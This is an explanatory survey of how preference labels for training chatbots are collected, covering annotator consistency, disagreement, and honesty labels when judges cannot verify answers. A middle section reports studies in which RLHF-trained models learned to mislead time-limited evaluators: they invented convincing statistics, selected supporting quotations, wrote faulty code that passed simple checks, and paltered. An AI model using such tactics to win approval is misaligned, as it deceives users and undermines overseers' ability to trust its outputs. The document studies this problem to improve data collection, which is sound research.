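Several experts are useful when a model will serve people with different standards, but getting them to agree can take a lot of time. Judging by Baig and colleagues' schedule, researchers spent about 90 hours on scoring and discussion to produce 92 comparisons. Before discussion, researchers' preferences matched those of others only 53% of the time. After discussion, the team kept only confident judgements with a large difference in score, and estimated agreement on the final set at 77%. This selection makes the labels more dependable, but it removes the close decisions that people might most want help with. Combining experts' votes can also hide legitimate differences, as it did with trained and general readers of fiction.

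Labels from one expert avoid that problem and make sense for a personal research assistant. But they also reflect that person's blind spots, which more labels from the same person cannot reveal. Before paying for 2,000 ratings, a collector could have the expert judge a small sample twice, several weeks apart. If the answers change as much as the business experts' scores did, a reward model will have little to learn from them.

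Outcomes can show that experts are wrong, and they are easy to collect when a computer can grade thousands of attempts. But they measure only what the grader checks. Pan and colleagues describe clean code as an example of good taste because it makes later changes easier, yet they label software by whether it passes the tests for a single task, so a clean solution and a hasty one would receive the same label if both passed. Business plans and research projects are even harder to judge by outcomes, since results take years and nobody learns how the rejected proposals would have turned out.

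For these slower decisions, collectors could record experts' preferences and confidence before work begins, then compare them with the results of many projects, since one success or failure would reveal little about an expert's judgement. A long record could show whose preferences deserve more weight in training.

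## Harm and contested values: whether annotators hold the preferences they report

Collectors depend on what annotators report to judge whether a chatbot's answer was offensive or politically fair. They have no later results to compare with these reports, as they do with experts' preferences about business plans and research projects. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that many of these reports do not reflect real preferences. They want developers to test whether annotators hold stable views before deciding how to combine those views.

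### Four kinds of answer

The argument draws on survey research. As Ghafouri and colleagues recount, the political scientist Philip Converse found in 1964 that people's answers to some political questions barely predicted their later answers to the same questions. Many seemed to have no opinion but answered anyway, perhaps to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Psychologists later found that people often form a preference while answering. For example, they choose differently when told that a treatment has a "90% survival rate" than when told that it has a "10% mortality rate". Some people also choose A over B when comparing them directly but score B higher when rating each separately.

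Ghafouri and colleagues use these findings to divide annotators' answers into four kinds.

| Kind of answer | How it arises | Proposed test | What to do with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The annotator has no opinion but answers anyway | Ask the same question again later | Exclude it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | The annotator forms a view while answering, based on whatever stands out | Ask an equivalent question in different words | Improve the question and interpret the answer cautiously |
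| Measurement artefact | The annotator misreads the item, misuses the scale or understands a criterion differently | Change the order of the options, or study how different groups interpret the question | Fix the task or screen annotators |
| Genuine preference | The annotator holds a real view, though perhaps not a settled one | Check that the answer passes the other tests and fits related answers | Use it for training |

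The first test measures test-retest reliability, which is how often an annotator gives the same answer when shown the same item again later. Someone who guesses between two options will match their earlier choice about half the time. On a 100-point scale, the researchers treat scores within about 15 points of each other as the same answer.

Non-attitudes and constructed preferences can both make an annotator's answers vary, so repeating questions is not enough to separate them. Ghafouri and colleagues therefore also look at the content being rated. If an annotator gives very different scores to a routine greeting, the researchers call this a non-attitude because they can think of no preference that would explain the variation. If the content concerns a controversial person, they are more likely to call it a constructed preference. The classification depends partly on what the researchers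 think people could care about.

### PRISM and PluriHarms

The researchers tested their ideas on two existing datasets. For the first, *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 English speakers born in 75 countries. They asked each person to hold six conversations with chatbots: two on any subject, two about something connected to their values and two about something controversial. Up to four models, from a set of 21, answered each opening message. Participants rated each response on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which the software recorded as a score from 1 to 100 that participants could not see. The conversation then continued with the highest-scoring model, which gave two responses at each later turn. Kirk and colleagues deliberately gave no guidelines on what made a response good.

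Li, Mire and colleagues (2026), in *PluriHarms*, asked 100 people in the United States to rate the same 150 requests to an AI assistant. Participants imagined that the assistant gave a helpful and accurate response, then scored the potential harm from 0 to 100. The researchers gave a question about the weather in Seattle as an example of the low end and a request for help with child trafficking as an example of the high end, and told participants to use their own values in between. A language model had written 11 versions of each of several thousand requests, ranging from harmless to clearly harmful. The researchers chose mostly borderline versions, and no more than two versions of the same request.

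Li and colleagues excluded eight people who failed attention checks. The remaining participants gave an average score of 92.0 to three additional, clearly harmful requests and 6.6 to three clearly harmless ones. They therefore understood the scale and could apply it, however they rated borderline requests.

### Different scores for similar items

Neither project had set out to repeat questions. Ghafouri and colleagues used software that measures similarity in meaning to find pairs of similar items that the same person had rated. They called a pair inconsistent if its scores differed by at least 15 points.

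PluriHarms found seven pairs of similar requests, which gave 673 pairs of scores from the 100 participants. It counted 240 of these (35.7%) as inconsistent. But for four of the seven pairs, the researchers themselves thought one request was more harmful than the other. In 106 of the 240 cases, the annotator had rated the more harmful request over 15 points higher, as the researchers expected.

The better evidence comes from the three pairs that the researchers judged equivalent, where 16.7% of the paired scores differed by more than 30 points. The rate was 5.0% for two questions about the education of Goldman Sachs executives and 24.2% for two requests about overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems, which one person scored 100 and 0.

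Even these pairs were not identical. In one pair, both requests asked how to find weaknesses in an app, but one specified that nobody would exploit them and the other asked for "detailed steps". Elsewhere, Ghafouri and colleagues treat a stated safe purpose as a reason to give a lower harm score. They accept that any difference in wording could be meaningful, and that only one researcher decided which requests were equivalent. They also ran a survey with reworded items, in which two of the 15 participants (about 13%) gave inconsistent scores.

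PRISM allows a stricter test because some people rated the same response to the same prompt, from the same model, more than once. The researchers found 44 such cases where the scores differed by at least 15 points. They classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as measurement artefacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. One participant gave the same friendly reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100. Another gave 87 and 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model; the answer could seem either balanced or evasive. In one case classified as an artefact, the chatbot had only repeated the user's words, and the participant scored the response 47 and 1.

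These cases do not show how common non-attitudes are, because the researchers selected them for being inconsistent. They also do not show that people lack opinions about contested values, because all 25 non-attitudes involved greetings, other routine exchanges or factual questions. Only four of the 44 cases involved ethical or political content, and the researchers classified three of those as constructed preferences and one as genuine.

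PRISM's design could also explain some of the differences. After the opening turn, participants rated two responses from the same model together, so identical replies may sometimes have appeared side by side. A participant who saw two sliders might have assumed the researchers wanted different scores. It is also hard to hit the same point twice on a slider without numbers, and Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that their scale adds some random variation to each person's scores.

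The overall rate of inconsistency in PRISM is uncertain. Ghafouri and colleagues report 136 inconsistent pairs of 683 (19.9%), but their robustness check at the same similarity threshold gives 24,138 of 43,933 (54.9%). They do not explain the difference.

### What happens when inconsistent annotators are removed

Ghafouri and colleagues report that removing the most inconsistent PluriHarms annotators changed the majority judgment of harm for 18.6% of prompts and moved mean ratings by 13.2 points, but their appendix supports smaller effects.

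For this analysis they measured inconsistency differently. They grouped the requests into themes, such as privacy or self-harm, and calculated for each annotator:

inconsistency ratio = variance of the annotator's scores within a theme / expected variance of the same number of their scores chosen at random

A ratio near 1 means that the annotator's scores varied as much within the theme as across random sets of requests. The researchers then split the annotators at the median. The more consistent half gave harm scores 13.19 points higher on average. Removing the less consistent half would raise the overall mean by about half as much, or 6.6 points.

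To test the effect on verdicts, the researchers repeatedly drew five annotators for each request and checked whether most had scored it above 50. Compared with drawing from everyone, drawing only from the more consistent half changed the verdict on 17 of the 150 requests (11.3%), and drawing only from the less consistent half changed it on 11. The reported 18.6% seems to come from adding the two, since 28 out of 150 is 18.7%. Removing half the annotators at random would also have changed some verdicts, because PluriHarms consists mainly of borderline requests, but the researchers did not report that comparison.

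The ratio may not measure reliability well either. Requests on the same theme differ in harm by design. An annotator who gives 90 to every request about firearms will look consistent, while one who scores a question about background checks differently from a request for help with smuggling will look inconsistent. Removing the second annotator could therefore discard the more careful judgements.

Removing inconsistent annotators could also discard a viewpoint. The less consistent half was more lenient, so a reward model trained without their ratings would probably learn a stricter standard of harm. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that demographic and psychological traits explained almost none of the differences in consistency, so inconsistent annotators do not belong to an identifiable group. But these annotators could still share an opinion about harm without sharing a background. Li and colleagues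 found that traits explained only 2.3% of the variation in harm ratings, although more educated, male and liberal participants tended to give lower scores.

PRISM shows how an average can hide the harm done by leaving people out. Kirk and colleagues simulated panels of 100 Americans choosing their favourite model for everyone else. The population as a whole rated all-white panels' choices at least as highly as representative panels' choices, but non-white participants were worse off. Ghafouri and colleagues also recommend caution about filtering out inconsistent annotators, and say nobody yet knows whether removing or down-weighting them produces better reward models.

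There is also evidence that people's harm ratings are partly stable. Li and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 each participant's scores on 100 requests and used it to predict that person's scores on the other 50. Its predictions were off by 19.6 points on average, compared with 25.4 when it was given the group's average scores instead. Some of the improvement may come from learning whether a person tends to give high or low scores, but the person's scores could not have helped if they had no pattern.

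### Weak preferences and absent ones

Answers from people with no opinion can still affect a reward model when they are completely random. Suppose 30% of answers to a comparison are coin flips and 90% of the rest favour A. The share of answers favouring A is then:

0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.9 = 78%

Under the Bradley–Terry model, a 90% share corresponds to a score difference of 2.20 and a 78% share to 1.27. A still scores higher, but its lead is over 40% smaller. The smaller lead matters when a model has to balance one quality against another. If 80% of annotators prefer longer answers and none of them are guessing, longer answers score 1.39 higher. The reward model would give length slightly more weight than avoiding the harm, even though people with an opinion agreed more strongly about the harm.

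The same 78% could also come from people who all lean weakly towards A and choose it 78% of the time. Asking everyone twice would distinguish the two situations:

- **Coin flips and fixed opinions:** If 30% of people always guess and the rest never change their minds, 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 85% of answers will be the same the second time.
- **A shared weak preference:** If everyone chooses A 78% of the time, 0.78² + 0.22² = 66% of answers will be the same.

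People repeat their answers less consistently in the second situation, although they all have a real preference. Low test-retest reliability alone therefore does not show that people have no opinion.

Ghafouri and colleagues accept much of this. They say that if someone chooses A in 75% of contexts, a developer can reasonably treat that as a weak preference and train on it. They object to treating it the same as a guess, or as a choice that changes with the wording or order of the options. They also doubt that a better statistical model of random error would solve the problem, because the inconsistent annotators in PluriHarms were more lenient rather than erring equally in both directions. That last argument depends on how well the inconsistency ratio measures inconsistency.

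Another possible explanation is inattention. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that people who passed attention checks still gave inconsistent scores, which makes widespread carelessness less likely. But PluriHarms used three checks in a task with a median time of 65 minutes, so annotators could easily have had occasional lapses.

### The same choices after three days

A direct test is to have people make the same choices again after a delay. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports such a test, using pairs of chatbot answers to participants' own questions. Only one answer in each pair used information about the participant from earlier conversations. Ten participants returned after three days and judged the same pairs without seeing their earlier choices.

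| First answer | Preferred the same response again | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| "Much better" | 34 of 46 | 73.9% |
| "Slightly better" | 17 of 29 | 58.6% |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68.0% |

People were more likely to repeat a strong preference, as one would expect if the labels are meaningful. But a gap this large would occur by chance about one time in six, and the comparisons came from only ten people. Answering "about the same" the second time counted as a failure to repeat the choice, so not every failure was a reversal. The study was about personalisation, so its rates may not apply to judgements of harm.

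The researchers kept only the "much better" judgements for their reward model because "slightly better" judgements were less reliable. This left 291 of the 673 judgements in which participants had chosen a side. Giving slight preferences less weight might have been better than discarding them. If each person had a fixed chance of choosing the answer they favoured, the repeat rates would imply a chance of about 85% for strong preferences and 71% for slight ones. In the Bradley–Terry model, these chances correspond to score differences of about 1.70 and 0.88, so a slight preference would carry roughly half as much information about the scores as a strong one.

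Repeat questions are fairly cheap. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5–8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items in between. At $0.50 per judgement, repeating 5% of 10,000 judgements would add $250 to a budget of $5,000. Ghafouri and colleagues also recommend 15 to 20 repeats per annotator, which at a 5–8% repeat rate requires each person to judge about 190 to 400 items. By comparison, PRISM participants rated fewer than 50 responses on average.

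Even 20 repeats give only a rough estimate of one person's consistency. If someone gives the same answer 68% of the time, the margin of error is about 20 percentage points. Collectors can learn more by pooling repeats across annotators to find which kinds of question people answer inconsistently. They could then improve those questions before deciding whether to remove any annotators.

### Mistakes, interpretations and values

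Annotators can each be consistent and still disagree. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) groups the causes by source: the data, the task and the annotators. It also distinguishes systematic variation, which a model can learn, from random variation. Ambiguous text, unclear instructions and personal values can all produce the same split vote but call for different responses.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, looked for these causes in the HelpSteer2 and MultiPref datasets, where several people had judged each pair. They selected pairs on which annotators favoured different answers, leaving out those where everyone reported a tie or only a slight preference. The selected pairs made up 24% of HelpSteer2 and 39% of MultiPref. Three of the researchers examined 50 disagreements from each dataset and recorded the likely causes, often more than one per pair.

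| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length or level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, as in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences, not annotators' mistakes. However, they inferred the causes from the answers without asking the annotators. If one answer was much longer than the other, length could plausibly explain the split, but some annotators might have been guessing. Repeat judgements of the same pairs would help to settle this, but neither dataset was built to provide them.

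When an answer contains an error, annotators may disagree because some missed it or because they differ on how much it matters. If most annotators miss the error, they need more time or a source to check against. Collectors should correct these oversights, since training a reward model on them does not improve it.

If annotators interpret a question differently, collectors need to make it clearer. Ghafouri and colleagues note that annotators who understand "helpful" differently could each apply their own meaning consistently and pass every repeat test. To detect this, collectors can ask annotators what they thought the word meant, or check whether groups with similar overall views answer particular items differently. They can then define the word or ask about each meaning separately, as DeepMind did with its specific rules for Sparrow.

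Some apparent inconsistencies in PluriHarms may have the same cause. In one pair of requests, both users asked which household objects people use to injure themselves, but one said they wanted to avoid the risks. Ghafouri and colleagues expected annotators to rate that user's request as less harmful. An annotator judging the user's intentions would probably agree, but one judging the information in the answer might see no difference. PluriHarms asked people to imagine an accurate and helpful response, so it was reasonable to judge the information.

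Sometimes a user's request is unclear, and each annotator favours the answer that fits their interpretation. A chatbot can deal with this by asking what the user meant. But Zhang and colleagues found that language models used as judges tend to pick a clear winner even when people disagree, and can penalise a chatbot for asking.

If annotators understand the question the same way, give stable answers and still disagree, clearer instructions can only hide the disagreement. In MultiPref, 20% of the disagreements involved two refusals that handled a sensitive request differently. Annotators may agree that a chatbot should not accept the premise of a prejudiced question but disagree about whether it should correct the user or reply more gently. Researchers collecting preferences need to keep these answers separate instead of treating the minority as wrong.

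Ordinary reward models are poor at detecting disagreement between annotators. Zhang and colleagues found that the Skywork reward model gave its preferred answer an average 84% chance of winning when annotators agreed on a winner, and 76% when most of them had called a tie. The researchers developed reward models that predict a range of scores for each answer, so that a wide range can signal disagreement. These models were better than standard ones at distinguishing disputed pairs from agreed ones. Another option is to train a separate model for each person or group, but this makes sense only if their preferences are stable enough to learn.

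A developer that offers everyone the same chatbot has to choose between people's competing preferences. In PRISM's US sample, the most popular model had only a 45% chance of being a participant's first choice when it appeared with three others selected at random.

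## Honesty when annotators cannot check the answer

Honesty can be hard to label, even though most factual questions have answers that don't depend on anybody's values. Annotators often have only a few minutes to judge an answer on a subject they don't know well, and they may be unable to find out whether it is true. Their labels then depend largely on how the answer is written, and a model trained on those labels can learn to sound convincing without becoming more accurate.

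### Three things an honesty label could measure

An honesty label could record whether a statement is true, whether it accurately reflects the model's evidence, or whether it seems honest to a reader. Suppose a user asks when a town's railway station opened, and a chatbot replies, "It opened in 1874." Even if that is true, the model may have picked the year only because many stations in the region opened around then, and so stated a guess as a fact. Or the station may have opened in 1876, but every document in the model's training data gave 1874 by mistake. The reply would then be false but would accurately reflect the model's evidence.

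The reply reads the same in all these cases. An annotator who sees only the text can tell that it is direct, specific and confident, which makes it seem honest. The annotator would need a history of the railway to check whether it is true, and could tell whether it was a guess only by knowing what the model had learned.

Expressions of doubt are just as hard to interpret. If all the model's sources were reliable and agreed, "I think it was 1874, but I'm not certain" misrepresents the evidence, even though it may seem more honest than a confident answer. A model can also learn to add such phrases to every answer, as InstructGPT may have done.

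Annotators can sometimes judge whether a model had reason to believe something if the developer tells them what information the model had, as Anthropic did in its example about flight prices.

### How confident wording hides errors

*Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) tested how an answer's tone affects the errors people notice, using five models that are now old.

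The models summarised news articles, wrote product descriptions and answered how-to questions. The researchers added a hidden instruction to write some outputs with authority, as if the model knew the subject very well, and others in a cautious and uncertain tone. They varied complexity with two more instructions, one to use short words suitable for a child and the other to use the long words and technical terms of an expert.

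Separate groups of crowdworkers then judged 1,500 outputs. One group scored overall quality from 1 to 5 using whatever criteria they thought important. Another marked whether each output contained any of seven kinds of error, and a third rated how assertive and complex it was. To estimate the true error rates, the researchers checked about 300 outputs themselves. The table shows how often each group found a factual error, excluding refusals.

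| Hidden instruction | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% |

Crowdworkers reported the most errors in the cautious outputs, where the researchers found the fewest. In the authoritative outputs, crowdworkers found errors less than a tenth as often as the researchers did. Complexity had little effect on the factual errors crowdworkers noticed, but it seems to have made repetition harder for them to notice. They marked repetition in 3.2% of the complex outputs, while the researchers marked it in 15.2%.

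Judging by their percentages, the researchers checked only 48 to 60 outputs for each instruction, so the apparent difference in true error rates between cautious and authoritative outputs could be due to chance. The fall in the errors that crowdworkers reported, from 7.1% to 2.2%, is more reliable because it is based on several times as many outputs.

Hosking and colleagues told the crowdworkers to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, but the pay suggests that few did much checking. They earned £0.60 for each pair of outputs, and median earnings were over £13 an hour, so they typically spent less than three minutes looking for seven kinds of error in two texts and scoring both.

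Tone also affected overall preference. Authoritative and complex outputs received slightly higher scores than those written without a hidden instruction, and cautious outputs received the lowest. Overall quality correlated with assertiveness at 0.68 and with complexity at 0.53. These correlations can't show that assertiveness raised the scores, because people may see a good answer as more assertive. The hidden instructions are better evidence of cause, but they changed more than tone. Models told to be cautious refused 24% of requests, compared with 3.5% without an instruction, and their remaining answers tended to be shorter.

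In an earlier experiment with 900 outputs, Hosking and colleagues estimated how much each kind of error lowered the overall score. Refusing a reasonable request lowered it most, while factual errors and misrepresentations of the user's request lowered it much less. Overall judgements therefore contain some information about accuracy, but a reward model has to detect it among stronger influences.

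### When more annotators make the label worse

Suppose annotators choose between a correct answer that says "probably" and a wrong one that sounds certain. Each annotator picks the correct but hedged answer 40% of the time, and five annotators choose independently. The correct answer wins the majority vote only if three, four or five of them pick it:

10 × 0.4³ × 0.6² + 5 × 0.4⁴ × 0.6 + 0.4⁵ = 0.230 + 0.077 + 0.010 = 0.317

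The majority is therefore right only 32% of the time, less often than a single annotator.

Using majority votes would also exaggerate the bias in the reward model. If the same 40% rate applied to many similar pairs, a Bradley–Terry model would score hedged answers 0.41 below confident ones when trained on individual labels, and 0.77 below when trained on the majority votes of five people. Collectors can avoid this exaggeration by keeping the individual votes, but the reward model would still score the wrong answers higher.

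Having annotators check the answer improves accuracy more than adding votes does. Suppose some annotators look up the answer and always choose correctly, while the rest choose correctly 40% of the time. Average accuracy rises to 50% if one annotator in six checks, and to 70% if half do. At 70%, a majority vote of five annotators is correct about 84% of the time.

Majority votes also work poorly for finding errors, because one person who finds a contradicting source may be right when everyone else has found nothing. Hosking and colleagues combined four crowdworkers' answers about each output by majority, averaging ties. If each crowdworker independently noticed 30% of the errors, this method would record about 22% of them. In the first row of the table, the crowdworkers' 4.3% is a similar share (21%) of the researchers' figure, so individual crowdworkers may have noticed more errors than the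 combined results show. Flagging an output whenever any of the four marked an error would catch 76% under the same assumptions, though someone would then have to sort out the false alarms.

### Training a model to satisfy judges with little time

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) examined what happens when training rewards answers that people are likely to accept. They chose two tasks with known answers so they could count how often people accepted wrong ones.

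In the first task, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words) on average, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. The evaluators were 35 native English speakers hired through Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. They saw the passage and the model's argument and had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. They earned $3 for a correct judgement and $1.50 for an incorrect one.

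In the second task, a model wrote a program to solve a problem. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to decide whether it was correct, and could run it on their own test cases. A program counted as correct only if it passed all the tests supplied with the problem, an average of 34. In both tasks, the researchers had trained the evaluators and removed people who were careless or inaccurate.

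The models started from Llama 2 and DeepSeek Coder, both now old. Wen and colleagues trained them with three rewards:

- **Judgements of arguments:** A reward model for question answering learned from people's judgements of answers and arguments in an earlier study.
- **General preferences:** Another reward model for question answering learned from votes on Chatbot Arena, the earlier name of LM Arena.
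- **Simple tests:** A program earned the reward if it passed the two easiest tests for its problem. The researchers chose this rule because people in a pilot study had relied on two or three simple tests.

After RLHF, evaluators accepted the models' outputs more often, by 6.0 percentage points with the first reward, 9.4 with the second and 14.3 with the third, but the outputs were hardly more likely to be correct. The table compares evaluators' mistakes on outputs from before and after RLHF.

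| Training reward | Wrong outputs accepted | All judgements that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Judgements of arguments | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| General preferences | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Simple tests for programs | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

The middle column includes only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the increase does not come from a change in which questions it got wrong. With the first reward, evaluators made mistakes in 58.5% of their judgements after training, more than the 50% expected from random guessing.

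Reduced effort does not explain why evaluators made more mistakes after the model was trained. They used the full three minutes for question answering both before and after training, and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model. Most evaluators made more mistakes (between 71% and 90%, depending on the reward), so a few gullible people did not cause the increase.

The evaluators' comments suggest how the outputs persuaded them. Both the original and trained models invented evidence, but the original's was sometimes irrelevant or nonsensical. The trained model invented convincing statistics, selected quotations that seemed to support its choice and no longer contradicted itself partway through an argument. Its faulty programs were harder to read, so people relied more on their own simple tests, which the programs often passed. In one case, the trained model's program passed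 all the evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the full set. The original model's program failed the evaluator's first test but passed 58.3% of the full set.

People's judgements of programs correlated at 0.59 with the simple two-test rule but at only 0.49 with correctness. Evaluators agreed with one another fairly well, with a correlation of 0.63 between two people's judgements, but this was partly because they relied on similar incomplete checks.

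### Rewarding correct answers directly

Wen and colleagues repeated the training with a reward that depended only on whether the output was correct. On a sample of 160 questions, correctness improved, while people's acceptance rose only slightly or fell. Their rate of accepting wrong outputs increased much less than with the original rewards. This is good evidence that inaccurate rewards caused much of the problem, because the base models and the way people judged the outputs stayed the same.

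For programs, people became more confident, and their confidence matched actual correctness more closely. In the question-answering task, however, the accurate reward depended only on the answer, not the argument. The arguments were often unconvincing, and many people marked themselves as unsure. A developer who wants trustworthy explanations therefore needs to judge the explanation as well as the final answer.

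### Missing information during training

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2025) found serious problems in the code for these experiments. The reward models for question answering saw the question, the two answers and the argument, but not the passage, so they had almost no way to reward correct answers. The model being trained saw only the first few hundred tokens of the passage. GPT-4o judged that 86–88% of these shortened passages did not contain enough information to answer the question.

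When Chandna and colleagues reran the original training with the Chatbot Arena reward, the model settled on one option, either A or B, and chose it about 98% of the time. It had apparently stopped working out the answer and learned only to argue for one.

They then gave both models the full passage, switched to Llama 3.1 and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original study it had fallen from about 52% to about 50%. When they used the shortened passages but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance, although it did not fall as the reward rose. Access to the full passage therefore explains most of the gain.

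Wen's team replied that it had limited the information intentionally, because people with little time can't check long documents either. Chandna and colleagues objected that the paper had not mentioned this choice, and that judges in the earlier research had other help, such as a tool for verifying quotations.

The objection greatly weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF makes models more misleading, since most developers would not deliberately withhold the passage. But Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study, and they do not dispute that optimising for human approval can encourage models to mislead. They also tested only the Chatbot Arena reward. Missing information affected the programming experiment less, because its reward came from running the programs. Still, about a third of the problem descriptions were cut short, and a strict length limit may have encouraged dense, unreadable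 code.

The question-answering experiment therefore shows what can happen when the reward contains almost no information about truth. Training on preferences from people who cannot check the answers creates a similar situation. Because the passages were shortened, the experiment also bears on whether models represent their evidence honestly. A model that has read only the opening of a story has no basis for quoting its ending, so an argument with invented quotations is dishonest even if the model happens to choose the correct answer.

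*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that after RLHF, evaluators gave more than 80% of a model's responses the top rating, a large increase. But the model also used more empty rhetoric, vague qualifiers and unverified claims in a test called Marketplace. Paltering, which means misleading people with statements that are literally true, also increased. The study measured misleading language, so it supports the general concern but doesn't show how often people accept false answers.

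### Citations and length in scientific answers

Citations can make an answer easier to check, but they can also make it look well supported to someone who never opens them. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, August 2026) analysed how citations relate to people's preferences between scientific answers written by language models. It used 12,249 comparisons by 102 researchers in the SciArena dataset and 169 comparisons in the ResearchQA dataset by annotators who had PhDs or were studying for them. Annotators in both projects could consult the sources.

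The researchers measured the diversity of an answer's citations with a standard formula:

diversity = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*

Here *p* is the share of citations that go to each source, and the sum covers all the sources. Eight citations to eight different sources give a diversity of 3. If five cite the same source and the other three each cite a different one, diversity falls to about 1.55.

The table shows how much an answer's chance of winning changed, in percentage points, when its advantage in one feature increased by one standard deviation and the other measured features stayed the same.

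| Feature | SciArena | ResearchQA |
|---|---|---|
| More diverse citations | +1.8 | +11.7 |
| More citations | −3.5 | −6.5 |
| Longer answer | −1.2 (not significant) | +21.4 |
| More citations missing from the reference list, or the reverse | Not measured | −10.1 |

Annotators preferred answers that cited a wider range of sources but made fewer citations overall. The effects in SciArena were small, however. More diverse citations raised an answer's chance of winning from 50% to only about 52%.

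Longer answers had no clear advantage in SciArena but a large one in ResearchQA. All the ResearchQA comparisons involved the same two models, so that advantage may partly reflect other differences between them. Hou and colleagues suggest that differences in annotators and collection methods may also explain the gap. In the Hosking study, crowdworkers liked longer answers until the answers became repetitive. Length can therefore mislead annotators, but how much varies between projects, so collectors should measure its effect in their own data.

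ResearchQA annotators also penalised answers whose citations did not match the reference list. This was reasonable, but they could spot a mismatch without opening any source. Hou and colleagues did not measure whether people read the sources or whether the sources supported the claims. They warn that experts can also make "lazy or heuristic assessments of citation quality", but they did not test this. The results are correlations, so they do not prove that adding or removing citations would change anyone's choice.

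Using language models as judges would not remove the problem. The four models that Hou and colleagues tested could not open the sources, and none penalised mismatched references as clearly as people did. In SciArena, three of them strongly favoured longer answers. When the researchers put wrong years in the reference lists, the judges' preference for those answers fell, but it fell less for impossible future years than for plausible wrong ones. So the judges responded to changes in the references but did not check them reliably.

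### Asking about accuracy separately

A common remedy is to ask annotators whether an answer is accurate as well as which answer they prefer. Annotators give factual errors little weight in an overall judgement, and a separate label lets the developer decide how much those errors should count. In the Hosking study, people who looked for specific errors before giving an overall score produced scores that tracked those errors more closely than people who gave only an overall score. Collectors could therefore ask about accuracy first if they want it to influence the overall choice, or use different annotators for each question if they want independent labels.

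But asking a separate question does not give annotators the knowledge to answer it. The crowdworkers in the Hosking study answered a separate question about factual errors and still missed most of the errors the researchers found. Wen's evaluators judged only correctness and earned more for being right, yet they accepted nearly two-thirds of the wrong answers after the model was trained with the first reward. These results are strong evidence against relying on a separate question alone.

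People also struggle to judge accuracy separately from their general impression of an answer. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed an answer that a model had written for a different request. Irrelevance does not make an answer's facts wrong, and the instructions told people to judge facts regardless of the request, but crowdworkers still reported more factual errors in these answers. The researchers suspect that people form an early opinion of an answer, which then affects their other judgements of it.

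A separate question about accuracy is more useful if annotators have enough time, suitable expertise and a way to check the answer, such as the source document, a search tool or criticism from another model. They also need a way to say that they could not determine the answer. Wen and colleagues offered an "unsure" option but paid less for it to discourage its use. Someone collecting training data could instead pay annotators in full for reporting that they could not check, then send those answers to a specialist or leave them out of the accuracy labels.

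Collectors can test whether the question works by mixing in answers they already know to be right or wrong. They could include a confident and a hedged version of each answer and compare how often annotators accept the wrong answers in each style. This would reveal a bias shared by the annotators, which agreement rates cannot detect. With 100 known wrong answers, an acceptance rate of 65% would have a margin of error of about nine percentage points, precise enough to detect effects as large as those in the question-answering experiments.

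Even perfect accuracy labels would not fully capture honesty. An annotator who checks each sentence separately may miss paltering, which means misleading someone with true statements. If a correct answer earns a reward while a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn nothing, a model gains by guessing confidently whenever it has any chance of being right.

Developers need more than the text of a single answer to judge whether a model is reporting what it has reason to believe. One approach is to look for signs of falsehood in the model's internal activity. Wen and colleagues tried this with a type of small classifier that had almost perfectly detected faulty programs from a model deliberately trained to write them. On their own RLHF-trained model, it did little better than guessing. That model may not have internally represented its faulty programs as faulty, in which case the programs misled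 people without the model misrepresenting what it believed. Another approach is to compare the model's stated confidence with its accuracy over many checked answers. If it is right only half the time when it claims to be 90% sure, its stated confidence is misleading, even if each answer seems honest.

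## Giving annotators tools, AI help and discussion

A confident wrong answer is less likely to mislead annotators who can look up the facts, run a program, read an AI model's criticism or talk to a colleague. But annotators can adopt a helper's mistakes as well as its corrections, and either will make them agree with each other more, so studies of assisted annotation need to show that the labels became more accurate as well as more consistent.

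### Three levels of help

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, tested whether help for annotators leads to a better reward model. The team, at the developer Skywork AI, gathered pairs of answers from more than 40 public datasets, each already marked with a winner. Fewer than 20 trained annotators, including some of the researchers, worked on the project. For the experiment, annotators checked the existing labels in three ways:

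1. **Unaided:** They saw only the conversation and the two answers.
2. **With notes:** They also saw notes written by language models, which gave the type of task, how objective and controversial the choice was, the qualities a user would want and a short guideline for judging that pair.
3. **With notes and tools:** They could also use search engines and AI models. They had to search the web when checking facts and have an AI model run any code. They could ask an AI model for its opinion but were not allowed to leave the decision to it.

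The same annotators worked in all three ways. They judged different pairs each time so that they could not rely on memory, but the three sets had a similar mix of tasks, objectivity and controversy. Before the annotators began, the researchers trained a reward model on each set, and the models' scores differed by no more than 0.6 points. The researchers then trained new reward models on the annotators' judgments.

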